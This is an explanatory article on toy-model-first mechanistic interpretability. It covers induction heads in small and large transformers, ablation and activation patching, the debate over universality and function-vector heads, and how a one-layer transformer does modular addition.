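# Toy-model-first interpretability: studying small networks to find mechanisms in large ones

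## The strategy and the ideas it relies on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what procedure the network carries out. They often compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code. In the toy-model-first approach, researchers who want to explain a behaviour of a large network first find a very small network that behaves the same way, analyse it as completely as they can, and then look for the same mechanism in the large one.

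Researchers start with small networks because the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more, too many for anyone to read one by one. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. A network with one or two layers has far less room for complexity to build up between input and output, so a researcher can hope to account for all of it.

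### Four steps

The recipe dates from the winter of 2022–23, when Neel Nanda, in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts for people entering the field, advised anyone facing a confusing behaviour to do the following:

1. Simplify. Find the smallest setting that still shows the behaviour and is still complex enough to be interesting.
2. Reverse-engineer the resulting network in as much detail as possible.
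3. Extrapolate. Decide which findings ought to hold elsewhere and, if possible, turn them into an automated test for the mechanism or for some part of it.
4. Verify. Look at other instances of the behaviour (larger models, different tasks, other random seeds, earlier moments in training) and see whether the findings hold there.

His example was grokking, in which a small network memorises its training data and then, after much more training, rather suddenly starts to get unseen examples right.

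Simplifying takes the most judgement because the researcher has to guess which traits of the large model produce a behaviour before anyone understands that behaviour. Nanda's rules of thumb are that cutting layers helps more than narrowing them, and that researchers should check that the next size down can't also do the task before they analyse a network. He counts both retraining the same toy model from a new random seed and finding the mechanism in a much larger model as verification. The second test is far harder, and a project can pass the first without examining the large model at all.

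Nanda gave two reasons for studying small language models. Some of their mechanisms recur in larger models, which gives researchers a head start on models too big to study whole. His main example was induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in a text. Studying small models also teaches researchers which concepts help in reverse-engineering a network and which tools mislead. He was less sure of this second benefit, since some techniques that work well on toy models seem to carry over badly. He guessed that the lessons generalise well enough to justify a good deal of exploration alongside careful testing, though he later revised this view. He called whether they generalise an "important and non-obvious scientific question" and said he would also learn something from being proven wrong.

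### What is inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, which begins the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for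 the next token.

The layers in between alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP layer passes the vector at each position separately through a large set of neurons.

Each head does two separable jobs. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. The output of a head at position $i$ is then

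$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x),$$

where the $W$ matrices are weights that the head learned in training and the softmax runs only over the current and earlier positions. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK circuit. It fixes $A$, the attention pattern, which records how much each position draws on each earlier one. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Programmers never compute attention this way because it would be hopelessly slow, but the result is identical and much easier to interpret.

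In a one-layer model, this separation explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's output depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights, though they look like noise if you see only the model's outputs.

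Reading even a one-layer model takes work. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table showing how each input token can affect each output token through a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues also left MLP layers out of their toy transformers because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they called this a major weakness. Nanda estimates that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a language model's parameters.

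### Removing parts and swapping them

Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated input. If a behaviour breaks down as a result, the component mattered for that behaviour.

The inference from an ablation is weaker than it sounds, whether or not the behaviour breaks. Some components support everything the model does, so removing one breaks the behaviour under study along with all the others. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use heavily, certain heads compensate when an important head is removed, so an ablation that has no effect may mean only that a backup took over.

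Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". She saves one internal activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information about which landmark the prompt named. Researchers usually measure this shift using the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", because the subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, such as a general push towards naming a European capital. Patching can miss a head that responds only when two conditions hold together, because patching in only one of them leaves the output unchanged.

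### Circuits, motifs and fingerprints

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, and a motif is a circuit pattern that recurs in different places, tasks or networks. None of these definitions is very precise, and Nanda calls both "circuit" and "motif" fuzzy in his *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

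A clock can illustrate these distinctions. Someone who dismantles a cheap wind-up clock will find an escapement, the catch that lets the gears advance one tooth at a time. The particular wheel and catch in that clock are a circuit. The escapement as a type of mechanism, which also appears in wristwatches and grandfather clocks at different sizes, is a motif. Escapements tick, so ticking is a fingerprint, a measurable sign that the motif is present. A microphone with a rule for what counts as a tick is a detector, and carrying it past every clock in a shop is a scan. The scan could also pick up many quartz clocks, which tick but have no escapement.

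Elhage and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with an early detector. Many heads in their one-layer model seemed to copy, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next. The OV circuit of a copying head sends a vector to something like itself, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales vectors without otherwise changing them) should be mostly positive, whereas a random matrix has equal numbers of positive and negative ones. By this test 10 of the 12 heads were copying, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the weights. But they pointed out that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy, so they treated the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

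### From vision networks to small transformers

The search for recurring circuits predates the work on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called the last claim universality.

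Olah and colleagues borrowed the word "motif" from systems biology, where it means a pattern that recurs in networks such as those of genes that regulate one another. Understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it. They described three in vision networks. In equivariance, a family of neurons detects the same feature at different angles, and the weights rotate with the angle; curve detectors are the standard example. In "unioning over cases", the network handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then joins them into a neuron that responds to both. In superposition, the network builds a clean car detector and then, one layer later, spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suspected that motifs might matter more in the long run than individual circuits.

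They admitted that for universality "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several vision networks of different design. They also thought circuits research could survive if universality were false, because researchers could focus on a few important models. Toy-model-first work depends much more on universality, because if a small network and a large one solve the same problem in unrelated ways, studying the small one offers little beyond good practice.

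Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish two forms of universality. In the strong form, the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar training. In the weak form, networks converge on similar principles but implement them with different circuits. They report evidence for the weak form but not the strong one. Nanda similarly thinks that the boldest version, a limited family of circuits that reflects deep principles of how networks learn, is probably false. If only the weak form holds, a detector that looks for exact weights from the toy model will often fail, and one that looks for what a component does has a better chance. Nanda also states the universality hypothesis for networks with similar tasks, data and architectures, and a two-layer network without MLPs differs greatly in architecture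 from GPT-3.

Olah and colleagues also began with a full-sized vision network. Researchers adopted the strategy of starting small when they moved to language models. Because modern models are so large, Elhage and colleagues found it most fruitful to begin with the simplest possible transformers and work upwards, hoping to find patterns that would apply to larger ones.

### Four kinds of toy model

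"Toy model" covers several quite different objects, and what a result implies for large models depends a good deal on which one produced it.

Small language models trained on ordinary text are the toy models most similar to large models. Nanda released twelve of them, with one to four layers, some with MLPs and some without. They are trained on the same sort of data as large models and by the same method, so a mechanism found in one has at least arisen under realistic training conditions.

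Models trained on a single algorithmic task, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, are much easier to study because the researcher knows exactly what the data contain and what a perfect solution looks like. Nanda called this interpretability "on easy mode". He thought these models were good for practice and for testing methods, and could be exciting when they captured a real puzzle, but he was generally less enthusiastic about them than about other lines of work. A solution that works for the task may have no counterpart in language modeling.

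Abstract models of a single phenomenon leave out even the task. The best-known one, built to study superposition, uses no text or attention and is trained to compress random vectors into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them.

Finally, researchers build some networks to contain an algorithm they already know. Olah and colleagues did this on a small scale after working out how InceptionV1 detects curves. They set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. Researchers can use such a network to check an explanation or a method against a known answer, but not to learn what training produces, since the network wasn't trained.

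*When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (Liu, 2026) uses a broader definition. It classifies both networks and their data as simple or complex, and counts every combination except a complex network on complex data as a toy model. This includes a full-sized language model on a simple, controlled task. So when a small network and a large one behave differently, the data may be the cause.

### What a case has to establish

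Explaining a large model by studying small networks involves three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The strategy requires researchers to understand the toy model correctly. Under the demanding standard that Olah and colleagues propose, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the circuit is small enough, researchers can work out these predictions mathematically.

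The pattern must also exist in the larger model. A distinctive structure in the weights or attention patterns is better evidence of this than the same behaviour or similar activity, neither of which is enough. As Olah and colleagues note, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, even though they are different features.

The pattern must also cause the behaviour in the larger model. An attention head can show the expected pattern while another component produces the behaviour, so researchers need to test this claim with ablation or patching in the large model, however thoroughly they have tested the toy model.

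A common objection to the causal claim is that a toy and a real model may behave alike for different reasons. This came up in a project Liu describes, in which an image-generating network showed an intriguing effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a simple network on two-dimensional data, but it was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the quantity they had measured in the toy didn't transfer. Liu's remedy was to approach the real case in smaller steps, by keeping the complex network and cutting the data to ten images, one from each class.

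## Induction heads: from two-layer models to large ones

Induction heads are the usual example of toy-model-first interpretability succeeding. Elhage and colleagues found them in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out from the weights how they operate. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then found them in every model size they checked above one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. They also proposed that these heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt, but that proposal has held up much less well than the other findings.

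### What one layer can learn

A transformer with no attention layers has only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so it can at most learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

One attention layer adds one term per head. Since layers only ever add to the residual stream, the logits at position $i$ of a one-layer attention-only model split into a sum:

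$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\; t_j$$

$t_j$ is the token at position $j$, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's slot of the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. Leaving position aside, the score that decides how much head $h$ attends from $i$ to $j$ is $t_i^T W_E^T W_Q^{hT} W_K^h W_E\, t_j$. So each head's term relates an earlier token, the current token, and a candidate for the next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C". One that they found in the weights is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

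Skip-trigrams learned in training can look like a general ability to complete patterns from earlier in the text. For example, many tokenisers store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token, but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it, as at the start of a paragraph. Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph" because they have learned that these particular tokens go together.

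A one-layer model can't use the order in which tokens appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zor Blick, where each name is one token, and later mentions "Zor" again. To predict "Blick", a head at the second "Zor" should attend to "Blick" because it came right after the first "Zor". But the attention score depends only on the tokens "Zor" and "Blick" and their positions, not on the token before "Blick". If the two names never occurred together in training, the weights contain no link between them either.

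### What the second layer adds

By the second layer, the residual stream at each position holds the outputs of the first-layer heads as well as the token itself. A second-layer head can therefore use a first-layer head's output in its query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

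Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. They multiplied the relevant weight matrices, compared the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices, and subtracted what random matrices would give. In the model they analysed, most heads took part in little or no composition. The exception was K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and some of the second-layer heads, which are the induction heads.

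On a text of the form "A B … A", the two heads work together as follows:

1. At B's position, the previous-token head attends one step back to A and writes a transformed copy of A into the residual stream. The stream at that position now records both the token B and the fact that A preceded it.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A. It computes the key at each earlier position from what the previous-token head wrote there. The query for A therefore matches the key at B's position.
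3. The induction head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B.

If the current token hasn't appeared before, an induction head attends mostly to a special marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

For this to work, two products of weight matrices need a particular structure. Write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for a head's OV circuit, with "prev" for the previous-token head and "ind" for the induction head:

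$$M_{\text{match}} = W_E^T\, W_Q^{\text{ind}\,T} W_K^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E, \qquad M_{\text{copy}} = W_U\, W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, W_E$$

$M_{\text{match}}$ and $M_{\text{copy}}$ are square matrices with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $a$, column $b$ of $M_{\text{match}}$ is the boost to attention at a position preceded by token $b$ when the current token is $a$. Induction requires this entry to be large when $a$ and $b$ are the same token. The entry in row $c$, column $b$ of $M_{\text{copy}}$ is the boost to the logit of $c$ when the head attends to $b$, and it should be large when $c$ and $b$ are the same token. Elhage and colleagues checked both matrices with their eigenvalue test for copying.

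"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plots attention heads by how positive the eigenvalues of two matrices are, one for the OV circuit and one for the QK circuit through K-composition. Every induction head sits in the extreme corner where both are positive. The paper considers whether this result is circular, since the heads were chosen partly for their large K-composition. It mostly isn't, because a large matrix product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the heads weren't chosen for their OV circuits. The heads also attend where the theory predicts when the model is run on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help.

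In a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described an independent replication that replaced the attention scores of the previous-token head and the induction head in two-layer models with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, an exact "attend one back" rule recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, an exact "A B … A" rule recovered only about 65%, and also allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Even in a two-layer model, then, the simple description misses roughly a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes.

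### Turning the mechanism into a test

Olsson and colleagues found the eigenvalue analysis much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour, as heads that show prefix matching and copying on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, which tests the QK circuit, the head attends to the token that immediately followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. (The paper's definition reverses this order, but its gloss, that the head attends to the token induction would predict next, makes the meaning clear.) In copying, which tests the OV circuit, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

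The prefix-matching score is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the version that Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the induction score. Draw 50 random tokens and write them out twice, so that they fill positions 1 to 100. Position 57 holds the seventh token of the second copy. The same token also stands at position 7, and the token that followed it stands at position 8. An induction head at position 57 should therefore attend to position 8, which is 49 places back. The offset is the same throughout the second copy, so the score is

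$$S = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=51}^{100} A_{i,\,i-49}$$

averaged over 1,000 such sequences. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far scores about 0.014. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 0, and so does a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, since that is 50 places back rather than 49. The score isn't foolproof: a head that attended 49 places back regardless of content would also get a perfect mark, though changing the length of the block would expose it. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times.

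To compute the copying score, they took the head's output on 25 random tokens and passed it straight to the unembedding. They subtracted the mean logit, discarded the negative values, and calculated the attended token's share of the remaining boost to tokens in the sample. They then rescaled this share to run from −1 to 1.

Identifying induction heads requires both the prefix-matching score and the copying score. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token but make it less likely to be predicted. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures only attention, so such a head would qualify as an induction head.

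Olsson and colleagues checked the scores against the eigenvalue measures in small attention-only models, where both are available, and found that they correlate well. This supports reading a high score as a sign of the two-head circuit in those models, but reading it that way in larger models is an extrapolation.

### Thirty-four models

The scan covered 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and only some had MLPs. The researchers trained some of these small models again on books alone. The other six were full-scale models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The researchers scored heads in the finished models and in snapshots saved during training, 200 for each small model and 14 or 15 for each full-scale one. They trained each model only once, so the scan provides little evidence about variation between random seeds.

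"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tried to connect induction heads to in-context learning, which it defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. It measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt later named this quantity the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot learning, in which a model continues a task from a few worked examples in its prompt.

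In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from below 0.15 nats to around 0.4, where it stayed. (Nats are the usual unit of loss; a difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve, which otherwise flattens smoothly, also has a small bump there. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change. The ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had neither the jump nor the bump.

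You can see the phase change in individual predictions. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model that has gone through it is much better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier instances of the name. It is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two things that happen together needn't be cause and effect, and Olsson and colleagues suggested a specific alternative. Perhaps the phase change is when a model first learns to compose heads across layers at all, and induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that become possible at that point. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

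$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own learned $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key for B now contains some information about A, even without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this modification did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. I think this is the best evidence against the alternative, at least in small models, because a one-layer model cannot compose layers.

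Ablation provides more direct evidence. The researchers zeroed out one head at a time, more than 50,000 times across models and snapshots, and recorded how the token-loss difference changed. In small attention-only models, almost all of it came from induction heads. The researchers held every attention pattern fixed during these ablations, so the results capture the information a head moves but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes to induction by steering a later head's attention, so this method would miss its main effect. The paper also lists unexplained results, including a head in one six-layer model that isn't an induction head but whose removal looks much like undoing the phase change.

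Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate heads in the full-scale models. The cost grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads and each test run also takes longer. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
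| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Part of the case that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models is that all the measurements look alike from two layers to forty. If a different mechanism takes over at some size, these measurements don't show it. But larger models have many more heads, and so more room for other kinds of composition. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that heads performing these other kinds of composition form during the same phase change and, above some size, together matter more than induction heads do.

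They also described three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test. On real text, one copies repeated passages word for word. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the word in the earlier versions that corresponds to the next word. A third handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads apply the same rule to looser matches, finding something like A and predicting something like what followed it. This is plausible, but three hand-picked heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

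### The same behaviour from different weights

A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head does induction, but not that it uses the same mechanism as the two-layer model.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second induction mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. In a sequence A B … A, an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position rather than its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, B. This uses Q-composition instead of K-composition and needs no previous-token head. It does require the residual stream to carry information about position. GPT-2's does, but Anthropic's own models in the study handled position differently and couldn't have used this mechanism.

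The two mechanisms fit the weak form of universality. The behavioural scores detect both kinds of head, but a test for the toy model's exact weight products could miss the ones in GPT-2. However, Elhage and colleagues reported that large models, like the small one, build many of their induction heads from K-composition with a previous-token head. In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, but in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them form in the first half of the layers.

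Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, try to explain mathematically why training produces one circuit rather than another. They consider a family of tasks that includes ordinary induction and $k$-hop induction, in which the model has to chain several lookups. In a two-hop task, if the context contains "A B" and "B C" and ends with "A", the model should look up what followed A, which is B, then look up what followed B, and output C.

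For attention-only transformers on such tasks, they prove that training never leaves a certain small region of the space of possible weights if it starts there. A few coordinates describe each network in this region, and each coordinate corresponds to an elementary operation of one component, such as matching a token with itself or shifting a position back by one. They use these coordinates to detect automatically which circuits a trained model has learned. They also find that when several circuits could solve the task, the random initial weights determine which one the model learns, with sharp boundaries between the starting points that lead to each.

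If this carries over to realistic training, two networks with the same design and data could learn different circuits for the same behaviour, and a researcher who had analysed only one of them wouldn't know. But it is far from certain to carry over. The proof covers only networks that start inside the region, the evidence that other networks move towards it is experimental, and the result on initialisation comes from a simplified setup.

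### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues said explicitly that they were measuring something broader than a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, though they expected the two to go together on average. Many researchers still took the results to mean that induction heads are the main reason models have this ability.

In Olsson and colleagues' own data, the token-loss difference after the phase change is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. They found this strange and traced it to large models gaining most of their advantage within the first ten or so tokens of a text, before the measurement begins. Whatever the explanation, a quantity that barely changes between these two models is a poor measure of the ability to learn new tasks from a prompt.

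Yin and Steinhardt directly tested the few-shot claim against a rival explanation based on function vectors. Two other research groups had found that some attention heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Adding this vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. An induction head finds a matching passage and copies what came next, while a function-vector (FV) head contributes a summary of what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

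Yin and Steinhardt computed each head's FV score with a form of activation patching. They averaged the head's activation over prompts with ten correct input–output pairs for a task, such as countries and their capitals. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the averaged activation into the model's run on the shuffled prompt. The score is the resulting gain in the model's output for the correct answer. Unlike the induction score, the FV score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, so we should expect heads with high FV scores to matter for such tasks. To reduce this circularity, Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to choose the FV heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them.

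The study compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no overlap in seven models and between 5% and 15% overlap in the other five. The two groups are still related. In most of the models, a typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head has a higher FV score than 90–95% of all heads.

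This correlation makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing FV heads. The gap between induction and FV heads shrank as they removed more heads, but the two top-ranked groups also overlap more as they get larger. So they repeated the experiment, this time sparing heads in the top 2% of the other ranking. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still hurt it substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing FV and induction heads grew with model size.

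The order reverses for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affects this metric more than removing FV heads does, though the difference becomes less distinct as models grow. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of metric explains most of the apparent conflict with earlier work. That seems right to me, though one result fits less well.

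In their models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues, however, found that induction heads accounted for nearly all of that difference in small attention-only models. The studies used different architectures and kinds of ablation, and either could explain the discrepancy.

The experiment shows that few-shot learning in the larger models doesn't depend much on the heads that are best at induction, but induction-like behaviour may still play some role. The FV heads that the experiment leaves intact have fairly high induction scores themselves, so a model without its top induction heads may still do a good deal of induction.

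The trend with size makes it harder to extrapolate from small models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and FV heads have similar effects on few-shot accuracy. A researcher who studied only that model would have had no reason to rank one above the other, and would have been wrong about the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of universality. Induction heads appear at every scale, but their importance for a given ability changes.

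In training snapshots, induction heads appear well before FV heads. Many FV heads start with high induction scores that fall as their FV scores rise, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change from FV to induction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes the more effective FV mechanism easier to learn. A better test of this than ablating heads in a finished model would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether FV heads still appear, because ablation after training shows only what the heads do at the end.

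## Modular addition: from a one-layer model to arithmetic in language models

Nanda's own example of the four-step recipe came from a transformer trained only on sums. Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number $p$, as hours do on a clock face, so when $p = 12$, 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does this, from the input tokens to the logits. Other researchers then found that very similar networks can do it differently. Language models with billions of parameters share some of the same ingredients, but it is much less clear that they use the same algorithm.

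### The task and the puzzle

Each input has the form "a b =", where $a$ and $b$ are numbers from 0 to 112, and the model has to output $a + b$ modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. Their transformer had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions.

The model got every training example right early on, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. Judging by accuracy alone, the model seems to make no progress for thousands of passes and then suddenly learn addition.

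### Adding by rotating

The embedding step places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Write $\theta$ for the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle of $b$ on the same circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using the identities

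$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi$$

which amount to turning through one angle and then through the other. The last weights in the network turn the result back by the angle of each candidate answer $c$ and add up the frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

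Here the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so that the answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With $k = 1$, the two numbers sit at 257.1° and 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, and that is where the number 2 sits. The scores for all seven candidates, with every $\alpha_k$ set to 1, are:

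| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| $k=2$ | −0.901 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| $k=3$ | 0.623 | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores only 1 − 0.623 = 0.377 higher than its neighbours. With all three frequencies, it scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5.

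The margin from a single frequency shrinks as $p$ grows. With $p = 113$ and $k = 14$, a candidate off by 8 scores 0.998. But it scores −0.990 at $k = 35$, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56 possible frequencies, enough to leave one clear peak.

To use the identities, the network must multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, which a linear layer can't do. An attention head can, because it multiplies each value by an attention weight that depends on both inputs. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the OV circuit's output vary at the same frequency, so the heads compute the needed products. The other two heads seem only to make the embeddings larger. Most MLP neurons also carry products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

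### The fingerprint

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of $p$ values as a sum of waves. If you apply it to the embedding matrix, treating each column as a function of the input number, only six of the 56 frequencies have a non-negligible size. Later parts of the network use five of these, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. A random matrix would spread its weight over all 56, so a few large Fourier components among many negligible ones are a sign of this mechanism.

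The key frequencies appear throughout the network. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation. The logit formula above explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

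The ablations are stronger evidence, because periodic structure could be present without affecting the model's output. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing all the non-key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions between the neurons and the logits halved the loss. Deleting only those ten made the model do worse than uniform guessing. The key frequencies are therefore both necessary and sufficient.

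*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) turns part of this fingerprint into one number. Write down every hidden feature's value for all $p^2$ input pairs in a table $H$. Average each feature over the pairs that have the same sum, subtract its overall mean, and compare what is left with the original variation:

$$A_H = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{add}} H \rVert^2}{\lVert C H \rVert^2}$$

$P_{\text{add}}$ does the averaging and subtracting, while $C$ only subtracts the mean. This "Fourier fraction" runs from 0 to 1 and can be computed without knowing the key frequencies in advance. But the averaging leaves any function of $a + b$ unchanged, so a network that stored the sum as 113 separate categories, with no preferred frequencies, would also score 1. The measure also gives more weight to neurons with larger activations, so it can change while the set of features stays the same.

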